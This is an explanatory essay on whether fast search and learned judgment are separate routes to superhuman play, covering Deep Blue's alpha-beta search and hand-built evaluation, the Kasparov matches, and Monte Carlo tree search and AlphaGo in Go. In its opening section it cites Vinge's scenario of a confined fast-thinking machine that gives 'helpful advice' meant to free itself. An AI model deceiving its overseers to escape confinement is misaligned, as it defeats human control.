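# Brute-force search versus learned judgment in chess and Go engines

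## What is the claim, and how can chess and Go test it?

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves, and the best have outplayed every human for years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining over a hundred million positions a second. Two decades later DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a far stronger program than any of Deep Blue's day while examining fewer than a hundred thousand positions a second. It evaluated those positions using what it had learned by playing against itself.

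There seem to be two kinds of superhuman player here, one that thinks fast and one that thinks well. Vernor Vinge drew this distinction before either machine existed, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while arguing that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He wrote that a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly could, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set it free. Vinge called this merely fast kind of mind weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be more than a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock. He conceded that it was hard to say what more, but he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was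 the better guide to what was coming.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later made a similar distinction. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster, while quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom holds that either could eventually lead to the other.

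In games, the distinction becomes the claim that fast search and better judgment are separate routes to superhuman performance. Search means examining positions that could arise from the current one before choosing a move. Judgment means assessing who stands better in a position and which moves look promising, without playing out further moves.

Vinge did not make this claim. If anything, his dog example counts against it, since a poor enough mind gets nowhere however fast it runs. He added that a dog's mind might be different if it were cleverly rewired first and then run at high speed, which suggests that speed and quality work together. The claim could therefore fail because speed is worth little without judgment, or because the two are too entangled to be called separate.

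Researchers can't test this in people, because they can't remove a person's judgment and leave the speed. They can do roughly that with a program. They can give it ten times as much computing time, replace its evaluation of positions, or prevent it from looking ahead, and then count the games it wins. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) gave related reasons for choosing chess as a problem for computers: the rules and the goal are exact, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. It has many more legal moves at each turn than chess, so researchers can use it to check whether a finding about chess also holds in a different game.

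### Looking ahead and judging

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root. Each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on until the game ends. A ply is one move by one player. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. Shannon calculated that a game of 40 moves by each side has about 10^120 possible lines of play. A machine that worked through one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

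Programs therefore stop searching long before the end of the game and use a rule called the evaluation function to score the positions they have reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the pairing of a search function with an evaluation function from a paper by Alan Turing in the early 1950s to Deep Blue.

Shannon's example evaluation function, f, totals each side's points and subtracts Black's total from White's. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, a pawn 1 and the king 200. Each side loses half a point for each weakness in its pawns (a doubled, backward or isolated pawn) and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move it has. If White is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, with ten more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 + 1, or 2 points in White's favour. The king's 200 points outweigh everything else combined, which makes checkmate decisive. Shannon called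 the half point and the tenth of a point rough estimates, and left room for further terms.

Minimax turns such scores into a choice of move. Marsland and Björnsson, in *From Minimax to Manhattan*, credit the method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. White wants the highest score and assumes that Black will answer each move with whatever makes the score lowest. For a search of two plies, White picks the move i that gives

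max over i of [ min over j of f(position after White's move i and Black's reply j) ]

In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Black's best replies leave White's moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A higher score among the nine positions would not change this choice, because Black would choose a different reply. When the search covers more plies, the program works back from the final positions to the current one, alternating between the maximum score on White's turns and the minimum on Black's.

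AlphaZero's judgment comes from a neural network, a function with a very large number of parameters that training adjusts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as (p, v) = f(s) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Given a position s, it returns a policy p and a value v. The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value predicts the result on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. A value of 0.5 could mean an even chance of a win or a draw, or three wins for every loss. The value serves the same purpose as Shannon's formula. The policy indicates which moves deserve attention before the program has tried any of them, which Shannon's formula cannot do.

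To compare engines one also needs a measure of strength, and the usual one is Elo, a rating scale on which the difference D between two players predicts the score between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 241 points above the opponent should score 80%. Since a draw counts as half a win, that could be 80 wins and 20 losses in a hundred games, or 60 wins and 40 draws. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only when the ratings come from the same pool of games, so an engine's rating from an engine tournament can't be compared with a human's. Silver and colleagues caution that strong chess players draw so often that the scale is compressed compared with Go.

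### Shannon's two types of program

Shannon posed the choice between speed and selection when no strong program existed. Turing had designed the first chess program only in 1947, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*, he tested it with pencil and paper, acting as the computer himself.

Shannon's "type A" program examines every line to a fixed depth and applies minimax to the results. He thought it would be slow and weak. Three moves by each side, or six plies, produce about a billion positions. At one microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic for 1950, the machine would take more than 16 minutes per move. Each further ply multiplies the work by about 30, so without shortcuts a machine 30 times as fast searches only one ply deeper in the same time. A type A program also stops at its fixed depth even in the middle of a check.

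Strong human players don't search this way. Shannon cited the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud while studying a position. One master considered 44 positions across sixteen lines, the longest nine plies deep.

A type B program imitates this with two extra functions. One checks whether a position is quiet, roughly whether any piece is under serious attack. The program follows each line for at least two moves, then stops when the position is quiet or after ten moves. The other function scores how worthwhile each move is to explore. Checks, captures and attacks score high, defensive moves lower, and most other moves lower still. The score a move needs rises as the line gets longer, so the program considers nearly every move at the root and only forcing moves further down. Shannon saw that a careless filter would discard moves that leave a piece where the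 opponent can take it, which look bad at first sight but are frequently very strong.

Early programmers favoured type B, but Marsland and Björnsson write that their programs often neglected good moves and played poorly. Plaat's reason for trying every move is that a harmless-looking one can lead to a deep attack. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Search*, faster hardware and better algorithms had put type A ahead by the 1970s. Type A's approach is now called brute-force search. It examines nearly all legal moves to some depth and relies on speed. Selective search, the descendant of type B, spends most of its effort on a few promising moves. Silver and colleagues place AlphaZero in the selective tradition, which they trace to Shannon.

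Shannon was not satisfied with type B either. He wrote that even this program relied too much on "brute force" and would play like a beginner who knew a few principles and had tremendous energy for calculation but no experience. Vinge's fast dog, four decades later, is nearly the same idea. A master, by contrast, recognises hundreds or thousands of familiar situations and uses them to direct the calculation. Shannon believed that a program built on such patterns would be much more efficient, but somebody would have to spell out every pattern with all its exceptions, and he found the known methods for making a program improve itself impractical. So he advised suiting the strategy to the machine, which was fast but poor at recognising patterns, and letting it calculate far more than a human would, with a little selection added.

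Selective search needs judgment to decide where to look, which complicates the comparison between Deep Blue and AlphaZero. The two machines differ in search speed, the shape of the search and the quality of evaluation, so comparing them cannot by itself show which of these accounts for the difference in playing strength.

### Three parts of the claim

To say that speed and judgment are separate routes is to say at least three things:

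1. Speed and judgment can vary independently, so that an engine can gain one while the other stays as it was.
2. Either of them alone is enough for superhuman play.
3. More of one makes up for less of the other.

To check independence, we can give an engine more time without changing its evaluation, or put a new evaluation into an old search, but search and evaluation are hard to separate. The formula in Shannon's paper gives nonsense in the middle of an exchange. When White captures a queen, White is a queen ahead for exactly one ply, until Black takes back. The program has to search to the end of the captures before its evaluation is reliable. A richer evaluation also usually takes longer to compute, so an engine that gains judgment this way searches more slowly.

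The word "alone" in the second part also needs care, because in extreme cases either search or judgment is enough. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary shows whether the player to move has a won or a lost position. A machine with that rule can play perfectly by looking at each legal move once. A chess program that followed every line to the end of the game would also play perfectly, with no judgment beyond recognising a win, a loss or a draw, but it would take 10^90 years. Real engines fall between these extremes, so a reasonable test of speed alone is a fast engine whose evaluation is cruder than a strong human's. The corresponding test of judgment is searchless play, in which the program chooses from the network's outputs alone, or after looking at each legal move once.

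Chess therefore has no exact counterpart to Vinge's dog. The game is finite, so a program that understood nothing about it would still find the best move given enough time. Experiments can measure how much time it needs. This is one reason to be careful about treating engines as stand-ins for minds.

Elo ratings can show how much extra speed a better evaluation is worth. Suppose that ten times as much thinking time raised an engine's rating by 241 points, and that a better evaluation at the original time limit raised it by the same amount. At that level of play, the better evaluation would be worth a tenfold increase in speed, though the equivalence could differ at other levels. Marsland and Björnsson, writing after Deep Blue's victory, described the chess knowledge in the programs of the day as primitive by human standards and thought that deep exhaustive search partly made up for it. They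 also held that each additional ply brought less benefit than the one before, and expected programmers to shift their effort from search to knowledge. If they were right, making up for poor judgment takes larger and larger increases in speed, and if an engine's judgment is bad enough, it may be impractical to close the gap with speed alone.

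## How did Deep Blue choose its moves, and how much of its strength was speed?

Deep Blue is the usual example of a machine that won by brute force. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane built it at IBM, after Hsu and Campbell had worked on a predecessor, Deep Thought, at Carnegie Mellon University. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that he initially wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. But by the time he designed the chips that beat Kasparov, he was prioritizing chess knowledge over speed.

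### Skipping moves that cannot matter

Alpha-beta search reaches the same decision as plain minimax with far less work. Suppose White can play A or B. The program has examined all of Black's replies to A, and the worst of them leaves White with 3 points. It then turns to B, and the first reply it examines leaves White with 2. The program can skip the remaining replies to B because Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so B is worth at most 2, less than A's 3.

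The name comes from two bounds the program keeps as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, which is 3 in this example. Beta is the lowest score Black can already hold White to. The program abandons a position as soon as its score can no longer fall between the two.

Hsu explains the reduction in search in terms of refutations. To reject a bad move, a program needs to find only one strong reply, but it must examine every answer to that reply to be sure the reply is strong. So levels of the tree where it examines one move alternate with levels where it examines them all. With b legal moves in each position and a depth of d plies, the number of final positions falls from b^d to roughly b^(d/2) at best. When d is even, the exact minimum is 2b^(d/2) − 1.

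Chess positions average about 35 legal moves by a common estimate, so a minimax search to 12 plies would have to score 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, positions. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta would need only about 3.7 billion. In its longer searches against Kasparov in 1997, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. At that speed, the full minimax tree would have taken about 850 years. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that a three-minute search reached 12.2 plies on average, counting only the depth to which the machine examined all moves. Deep Blue therefore searched about six times as many positions as the alpha-beta minimum for 12 plies. The extra positions came from imperfect move ordering, exchanges of pieces, and lines that it followed well past the twelfth ply.

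Move ordering matters because the program saves work only if it examines good moves early. If it had started with B in the example, it would have had no score of 3 to compare B with and would have had to examine every reply to both moves. In the worst order, alpha-beta examines as many positions as minimax. Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, beginning with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then the other moves, beginning with the most central. This ordering is a very crude judgment about which moves look promising, but without some such judgment the machine could not have searched anywhere near 12 plies.

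### The machine

Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors. Each processor controlled 16 chess chips, 480 in total. Each chip could generate moves, search and evaluate positions on its own, at a rate of 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position.

The search had three layers. In Hsu's example of a 12-ply search, one processor acts as the master and searches the first four plies, which produces about a thousand positions. All 30 processors search those positions for four more plies, which multiplies the number by another thousand. The chips search the last four plies. The software on the processors handled fewer than 1% of the positions but controlled the search for about two thirds of its depth, so it could apply elaborate rules about where to look without slowing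 the machine down.

The chips kept following captures, and in some conditions checks, past the final ply until the position settled. This is called quiescence search, and it keeps the program from scoring a position in the middle of an exchange. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by two to four, while four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

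The 480 chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second, but they managed around 100 million in tactical positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones. Campbell and colleagues estimated from indirect evidence that the parallel search was about 8% efficient in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones, which would mean that the 480 chips did the work of roughly 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated ones. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide up because the program uses the score of the first move to decide what it can skip in the others. At many positions, Deep Blue had to finish the first move before sharing out the rest. Some lines also produced much larger trees than others, and the master processor was a bottleneck. Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead.

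The team had a numerical reason for wanting a lot of speed. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, had made Belle play against itself at different search depths. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) report in *Deep Blue System Overview* that each extra ply added about 200 rating points and needed about six times the speed. (Alpha-beta search with good move ordering should need about that increase, since the square root of 35 is 5.9.) That makes nearly 80 points for each doubling of speed, which they round up to almost 100.

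They then used this slope to estimate the speed needed to match Kasparov, who had beaten Deep Thought easily in 1989. He was about 350 points ahead, and they allowed him another 200 for having studied the machine's games. To make up 550 points, a machine would need to search about three plies deeper, which would require about 150 million positions a second, or 216 times Deep Thought's 700,000.

Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second when it narrowly beat Kasparov, which fit the forecast. But the forecast was based on speed alone, and the chips had also gained chess knowledge, so it could have been right for the wrong reason. Thompson had also found that searching deeper helped less beyond eight plies. Faster machines later didn't show this decline, and Deep Thought played well above what Belle's curve predicted for its speed. Hsu and colleagues found it hard to say why, but suggested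 that selective search might be responsible, or that deep searchers need different kinds of chess knowledge.

### Following forcing lines

Campbell and colleagues decided that Deep Blue should search every line to some minimum depth, as insurance against simple errors, and follow forcing lines much further. Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated deeper than the machine, and Kasparov had a reputation for complex attacks.

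Here, a move is forced when it is much better than every alternative. The clearest example is the only legal way out of check. Sacrifices and mating attacks often consist of a string of threats, each with one adequate reply. Ideally, the program would search two plies deeper for each forcing move and its forced reply, but the tree would then grow so fast that the search would practically never end.

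When a move looked forced, Deep Blue credited the side playing it with extra search depth, in steps of a quarter of a ply. A move with no legal alternative could add two full plies, and a move that was one of two or three good ones added less. The program also looked for threats by letting one side pass. If that side then lost quickly, it was under threat and probably had few sensible options.

A single forced move usually did not deepen the search, because the program extended a line only once a side had accumulated more than two plies of credit. A credit of 2.5 added one ply, and a credit of 3.25 added two. The other side had to give up the same amount, so that both players could not keep extending the same line. Moves near the start of a line generally received more credit than moves far down it.

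Campbell and colleagues show the effect on two positions from the 1997 match, using Deep Blue Jr., a single-processor version of the machine. The first position came from a tactical moment in game 2. They estimated that its longest lines reached 29 to 39 plies in a search with a nominal depth of 12. The second, from game 5, looked quiet, but its longest lines reached 30 to 40 plies, and they concluded that it was rather tactical.

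In the team's experiments, the extensions reduced the uniform search depth by about two plies. If each ply multiplies the work by six, two plies multiply it by 36, so the extensions would have taken up nearly all of the machine's effort. The earlier comparison of 23 billion positions with a minimum of 3.7 billion implies a smaller share. Both estimates are rough, but by either one, most of the positions Deep Blue examined lay outside the smallest tree that a uniform 12-ply search would need.

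"Brute force" therefore describes only part of the search. Deep Blue examined nearly all legal moves for about 12 plies, as a type A program does, and then used much of its speed to search selected lines more deeply. It avoided the main weakness of Shannon's type B because its extensions mostly added depth to promising lines rather than removing unpromising ones. It had no learned sense of which moves were forced, so it identified them by searching the alternatives to a reduced depth and comparing the scores. Deep Blue thus used speed partly in place of the judgment a human player would use.

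### Eight thousand features

At the end of a line of moves, the chip added up the values of the features it detected in the position. It could recognize about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns of pawns and attacking pieces around a king. The chip first made a fast evaluation based on the pieces and their positions, which took a single clock cycle. It then made a slower evaluation, which took 11 cycles, by scanning the board one column at a time for subtler features.

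The chip could often skip its slow evaluation. A search that tries every move reaches many lopsided positions, and a careful assessment of the pawn structure is unnecessary when one side has just given away its queen. Hsu estimated that in a typical 12-ply brute-force search, 60% to 90% of positions are out of balance by more than a pawn. At realistic depths, the chips needed the slow evaluation for only about 15% of positions.

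Adding features to the evaluation normally slows a chess program down, but Deep Blue's chips evaluated each position in a fixed time, so the team could add thousands of features without losing speed. However, the evaluation took up most of the chip, and the design took years. Once the chips were made, the team could change the features' weights but not add new features.

The "rooks on files" table gives an idea of the detail. A file is a column of the board, and a rook is usually stronger on a file without pawns in its way. For each side and each file, the chip determined:

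- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file
- which of four kinds of blockage or protection the enemy had there
- whether the side's own pawn stood on the file
- whether it had zero, one or two rooks there that were not behind its own pawns
- how central the file was, on a scale of four

Multiplying the possibilities gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4, or 192 entries for each side. Each entry held a basic value and two multipliers between a half and two, one for when the kings had castled on the same side and one for when they had castled on opposite sides. If the file was near the enemy king, the chip multiplied the basic value by the multiplier that applied and added the result to its king-safety score. It reduced that score as pieces left the board.

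As an exception, a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn received about half the value of an unblocked file, because the pawn might soon leave the file. Campbell and colleagues write that this feature was critically important in game 2 of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

The Deep Blue team wrote many of the patterns Shannon had wanted into the program, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who played against the machine to find its weaknesses. The team created most of the features and set most of the weights by hand, with a little help from automated tools. One tool identified features that seemed to need more context. Another showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the 1997 match.

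Deep Blue also relied on human judgment in the openings. Grandmasters prepared a book of about 4,000 positions, and the team used 700,000 grandmaster games to assign bonuses to moves that strong players had favoured. A bonus could be worth up to half a pawn, and sometimes the machine played a move from this collection of games without searching. In game 2, its first 17 moves came from the book and the collection.

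### The two matches

Kasparov and Deep Blue first played a match in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the first game, the score was level after four, and Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2. Hsu thought Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and that computation speed alone had not been enough. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
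|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
| Features in the evaluation | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Deep Blue's score | 2 out of 6 | 3.5 out of 6 |

Campbell and colleagues report that, between the matches, the team judged the search acceptable and spent the vast majority of its time designing, testing and tuning the new evaluation. The parallel search code hardly changed. Campbell told AI Business, in *25 Years Ago Today*, that the team had doubled the machine's speed and also given it "better judgement about chess positions", and that Kasparov could no longer use his tricks from 1996.

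But the hours a team spends on something don't measure how many points it adds. The rise in Deep Blue's match score from 2 points to 3.5 corresponds to about 180 Elo points. If Deep Blue gained from speed at the same rate as Belle, doubling its speed should have added 80 to 100 of those, leaving about half the improvement to knowledge and everything else.

But twelve games are far too few for this kind of accounting. If Deep Blue had not improved at all, and its chances of winning, drawing and losing each game had matched its combined record over the two matches, it would still have scored at least a point and a half more in the second match than in the first about one time in six. The team understood how much luck was involved. Three weeks after the 1996 defeat, Hsu told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that even the same machine could win next time. Campbell recalled in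 Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that, even going into the last game, he had thought a drawn match the most likely result.

More games would not have shown how much of Deep Blue's improvement came from speed and how much from its evaluation, because both changed at once. Someone would have had to test each change separately against Kasparov, with the new evaluation at the old speed and the old evaluation at the new speed.

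Kasparov also changed how he played. Sadler (2024), in *Deep Blue rediscovered*, recounts from Kasparov's own book that he played the early games of the rematch more passively than he liked, to get a sense of the machine. Sadler, a grandmaster, also thinks that seeing several grandmasters on IBM's side made Kasparov very nervous. If so, some of the effect of IBM's chess knowledge came from unsettling him. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he resigned game 2 in a position that may have been a draw, and in game 6 he played a move he knew could invite a very strong piece sacrifice. If game 2 had been a draw and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

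### Better evidence than the matches

The closest thing to a controlled experiment came from a hardware bug that, in early 1997, held a single Deep Blue chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a PC. The chip won all ten games the team played against two of the top commercial programs. Hsu concluded with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. On Belle, an earlier chess machine, a gain of 200 points would have taken about six times the speed.

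So the Deep Blue chip was much better than the commercial programs even at equal speed. Fotland (1998) notes in *Deep Blue chip talk* that Hsu, in a lecture on the chips, called the evaluation function the key to success. The evidence for this is good, but the chip and the commercial programs also differed in how they searched, so evaluation may not explain the whole margin. Hsu warned that the margin was a poor measure of real playing strength, because the chip repeatedly exploited the same serious weaknesses in its opponents.

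The record of Deep Blue Jr. is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. With 24 of the old chips, it scored 2.5 out of 6 against three grandmasters before the first match. With the new chips, which were only about a quarter faster, it scored 3 out of 4 against two others. It also beat the grandmasters working on the project by better than three to one, which Hsu took to mean a rating above 2700, or among the world's top ten players. Deep Blue Jr. examined 20 to 30 million positions a second, roughly a fifth of the full machine's average.

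In his 1998 slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu still treated fast search as apparently necessary and doubted only that it was sufficient. Deep Thought had played at grandmaster strength in tournaments, but in a serious match a human could study its mistakes and steer the game towards them. Similarly, in 1984 the International Master David Levy had beaten Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0. On this view, speed brought a machine close to the champion's level, but it also needed chess knowledge to correct weaknesses he could exploit.

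The team needed the speed. Hoane told Horgan that techniques for imitating human judgment had "failed miserably", and Campbell was amazed at how much computation it took to get close to the best players. Deep Blue's evaluation was elaborate for a program but surely cruder than Kasparov's, and a human player can examine only a tiny fraction as many positions as Deep Blue did. To that extent the match supports the idea that speed can make up for weaker judgment, though it doesn't show that speed could have made up for an evaluation as simple as Shannon's.

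A program also needs less speed if it searches more efficiently. Deep Blue's team left out most of the pruning methods that later engines used to discard unpromising moves, because they had not seen enough evidence for them. Campbell and colleagues later thought that pruning might have improved the search significantly. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports tests of Stockfish 8, a later alpha-beta engine that also had a handwritten evaluation, with its computing power cut to the level of older machines. It still rated about 3,000 on the equivalent of an ordinary 1997 PC, and fell to Kasparov's level only on the equivalent of a 1994 desktop computer. Those ratings are extrapolations, and the program never played Kasparov. But if they are roughly right, a program with better methods could have matched him in 1997 without a supercomputer.

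## Why did fast search fail in Go, and what did AlphaGo add?

Deep Blue's methods did not carry over to Go. In 1998, a year after Kasparov's defeat, the computer scientist Martin Müller played Many Faces of Go, one of the leading programs, and let it start with a handicap of 29 stones already on the board. In *Computer Go Research* (2015), Müller reports that he still won by 6 points.

Fast search failed in Go because a position has many more legal moves than in chess, which makes a full search much slower, and because nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for Go.

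### What the extra moves cost

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position in Go and 35 in chess. With perfect move ordering, a 12-ply alpha-beta search has to score about 3.7 billion positions in chess and about 490 trillion (2 × 250^6) in Go. At Deep Blue's average of 126 million positions a second, the chess search would take 29 seconds and the Go search about 45 days.

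The loss looks less drastic when measured in plies. Searching eight plies of Go requires at least 2 × 250^4, or about 7.8 billion, positions, which a machine as fast as Deep Blue could cover in a minute. Go's extra moves would therefore have made its search about four plies shallower. Belle gained about 200 rating points per ply, and at that rate losing four plies would reduce a world champion to a strong club player. The rate comes from chess and may not apply to Go, but no Go program of the 1990s came close to the level of a strong club player.

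### Why nobody could write the evaluation

A chess program can tell a lot about who is winning by counting the pieces. In Go, all stones are alike, and the score depends on which groups of stones will survive. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead even while still on the board, so a program has to work out which groups are alive before it can count territory.

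Territory is also a poor guide midgame, because a player who is behind on territory often has the better strategic position. According to Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a stone's effects may not appear until hundreds of moves later, and the best handwritten evaluation functions judged positions at a beginner's level.

Deep Blue's chips handled unsettled positions by searching until the captures were over. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, explained in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that this doesn't work in Go because most positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available, so the search has no natural place to stop.

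Coulom also pointed to the best evidence that evaluating positions was a greater obstacle than the number of legal moves. Beginners often play Go on a smaller board, with 9 lines each way instead of 19. Small-board Go has about as many legal moves per position as chess and fewer possible positions overall, yet chess methods failed to produce a program stronger than experienced human players. Müller and two colleagues agreed, calling evaluation the "bigger problem" in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*

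### Hsu's forecast

Hsu, Deep Blue's chip designer, believed speed could overcome both obstacles. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that brute force would produce a Go machine as strong as a world champion within ten years. He thought Deep Blue's evaluation function had probably been no better than a middling amateur at grading a single position, and that the machine had beaten Kasparov by grading 200 million positions a second. He called this substitution of search for judgment the essence of the brute-force method.

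To deal with breadth, Hsu proposed null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used. The program simulates one side passing, which gives the opponent two moves in a row. If the side that passed still stands well after a shallow search, the program treats the position as good and stops analysing it. Hsu estimated that adding this to alpha-beta search reduces the effective number of moves per position to its fourth root. With 250 legal moves, that leaves about 4 per ply, compared with 6 for alpha-beta alone in chess. On this reasoning, a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies in Go.

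Hsu wanted the extra speed for evaluation. He estimated that finding out whether one group lives takes a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A board may easily have more than ten such groups, and because they affect one another, the number of positions to search could multiply to about a million to the tenth power. Hsu hoped to avoid this by storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until something relevant changed. Evaluating a whole position might then take no more searching than settling a single group.

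He expected to get the necessary speed from three sources, each providing a hundredfold gain: newer chips, running 480 of them together, and another decade of progress in hardware. Together they would make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, at more than 100 trillion positions a second, though his gut feeling was that a trillion would be enough. He thus allowed for up to a millionfold increase in speed to handle evaluation, with no extra speed for breadth.

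Numenware's blog post in reply, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, objected that deciding which stones are alive is as hard as choosing a move. The fights are also so entangled that a program would spend a lot of time checking which stored answers were still correct. The post recommended a different use of speed, which Go programmers had recently adopted.

### Getting an evaluation from random games

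To evaluate a position by playouts, a program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many times, and uses the share of wins as the evaluation. Müller shows that single playouts look almost random, but the average of 100 already gives a sensible picture of the board. The program needs to know only the rules, and it doesn't have to guess which groups will live because it scores only finished games.

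Coulom's 2006 paper combined playouts with a growing tree, and this became Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It follows the tree it has built so far, choosing a move at each position.
2. When it leaves the tree, it adds one new position.
3. It plays a random game from there to the end.
4. It updates the number of wins and visits for every position along the path.

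It then usually plays the move with the most wins, since 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts is safer evidence than 7 in 10.

In the first step, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. Gelly and colleagues describe the best-known rule, UCT, which picks the move with the highest value of

W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

Here W is the number of playouts won after the move, N is the number of times the program has tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves in the position, and C is a constant. Suppose that three moves have won 0 of 1, 6 of 7 and 2 of 3 playouts. With C at 0.5, they score 0.77, 1.15 and 1.11, so the program tries the second move again. With C at 1, they score 1.55, 1.44 and 1.56, so it tries the third move instead.

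The tree soon becomes very lopsided. In one search by the program Fuego, Müller counted more than 14,000 of 18,000 playouts on a single move. MCTS is therefore selective, but its basic form needs no prior judgment about where to look, because earlier playouts guide the search.

More computing time gave a better evaluation. Against GNU Go, an older type of program, Crazy Stone won 25% of its games on the small board with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Coulom found that it won because it evaluated the whole board better, and lost because some tactics were too deep for it. Averaging random games shows roughly who is ahead, but random players will rarely find a long sequence in which every move has to be right.

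On the full board, the older programs had reached 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and each step is worth about one handicap stone. By 2012 the MCTS program Zen had reached 4 dan, nine steps above them, which put it in the top 5% of the server's ranked players.

Then progress slowed. In 2010, Zen beat a professional with a six-stone handicap. By 2014, Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap. In 2015, shortly before AlphaGo's first match, Müller reported that programs sometimes won with four stones but lost with three.

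The programs did much better on the small board. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues) placed them very close to the best humans there after matches in 2009, though professionals could still beat Zen 6–0 in 2012 by reading critical lines more deeply. So once playouts had provided a usable evaluation, the size of the full board held the programs back. A larger board has more moves to search, but it also has more fights to evaluate, and Müller notes that most programs could resolve one life-and-death fight but not two at once.

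Gelly and colleagues warn that stronger playouts can make the whole program weaker. More careful moves take longer to choose, so the program completes fewer games. If the moves also become too predictable, the playouts repeat the same mistakes, and averaging no longer removes them.

### AlphaGo's two networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree and the playouts and added two neural networks, a policy network and a value network. Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs on KGS. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier work. They then trained a copy by self-play, making moves that led to wins more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

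The value network memorised game results when the team trained it on complete human games, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same outcome. So the team generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on a single position from each.

The policy network narrows the search. At each position in the tree, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the move's average result so far and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. A move with a probability of 40% starts with 40 times the bonus of a move at 1%, so AlphaGo normally looks at it first. The bonus shrinks with each visit, so AlphaGo can turn to unlikely moves if the likelier ones give poor results.

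The value network shortens the search by estimating the result without playing the game out. AlphaGo still ran a fast playout from each new position, however, and averaged the two:

V = 0.5 × (value network's prediction) + 0.5 × (result of the playout)

A much simpler policy chose the playout moves. It took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but predicted only 24% of human moves.

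### Testing the parts

The self-play policy network, using no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi. Learned judgment therefore beat extensive search here, but Pachi played at a 2-dan amateur level, far below the best humans.

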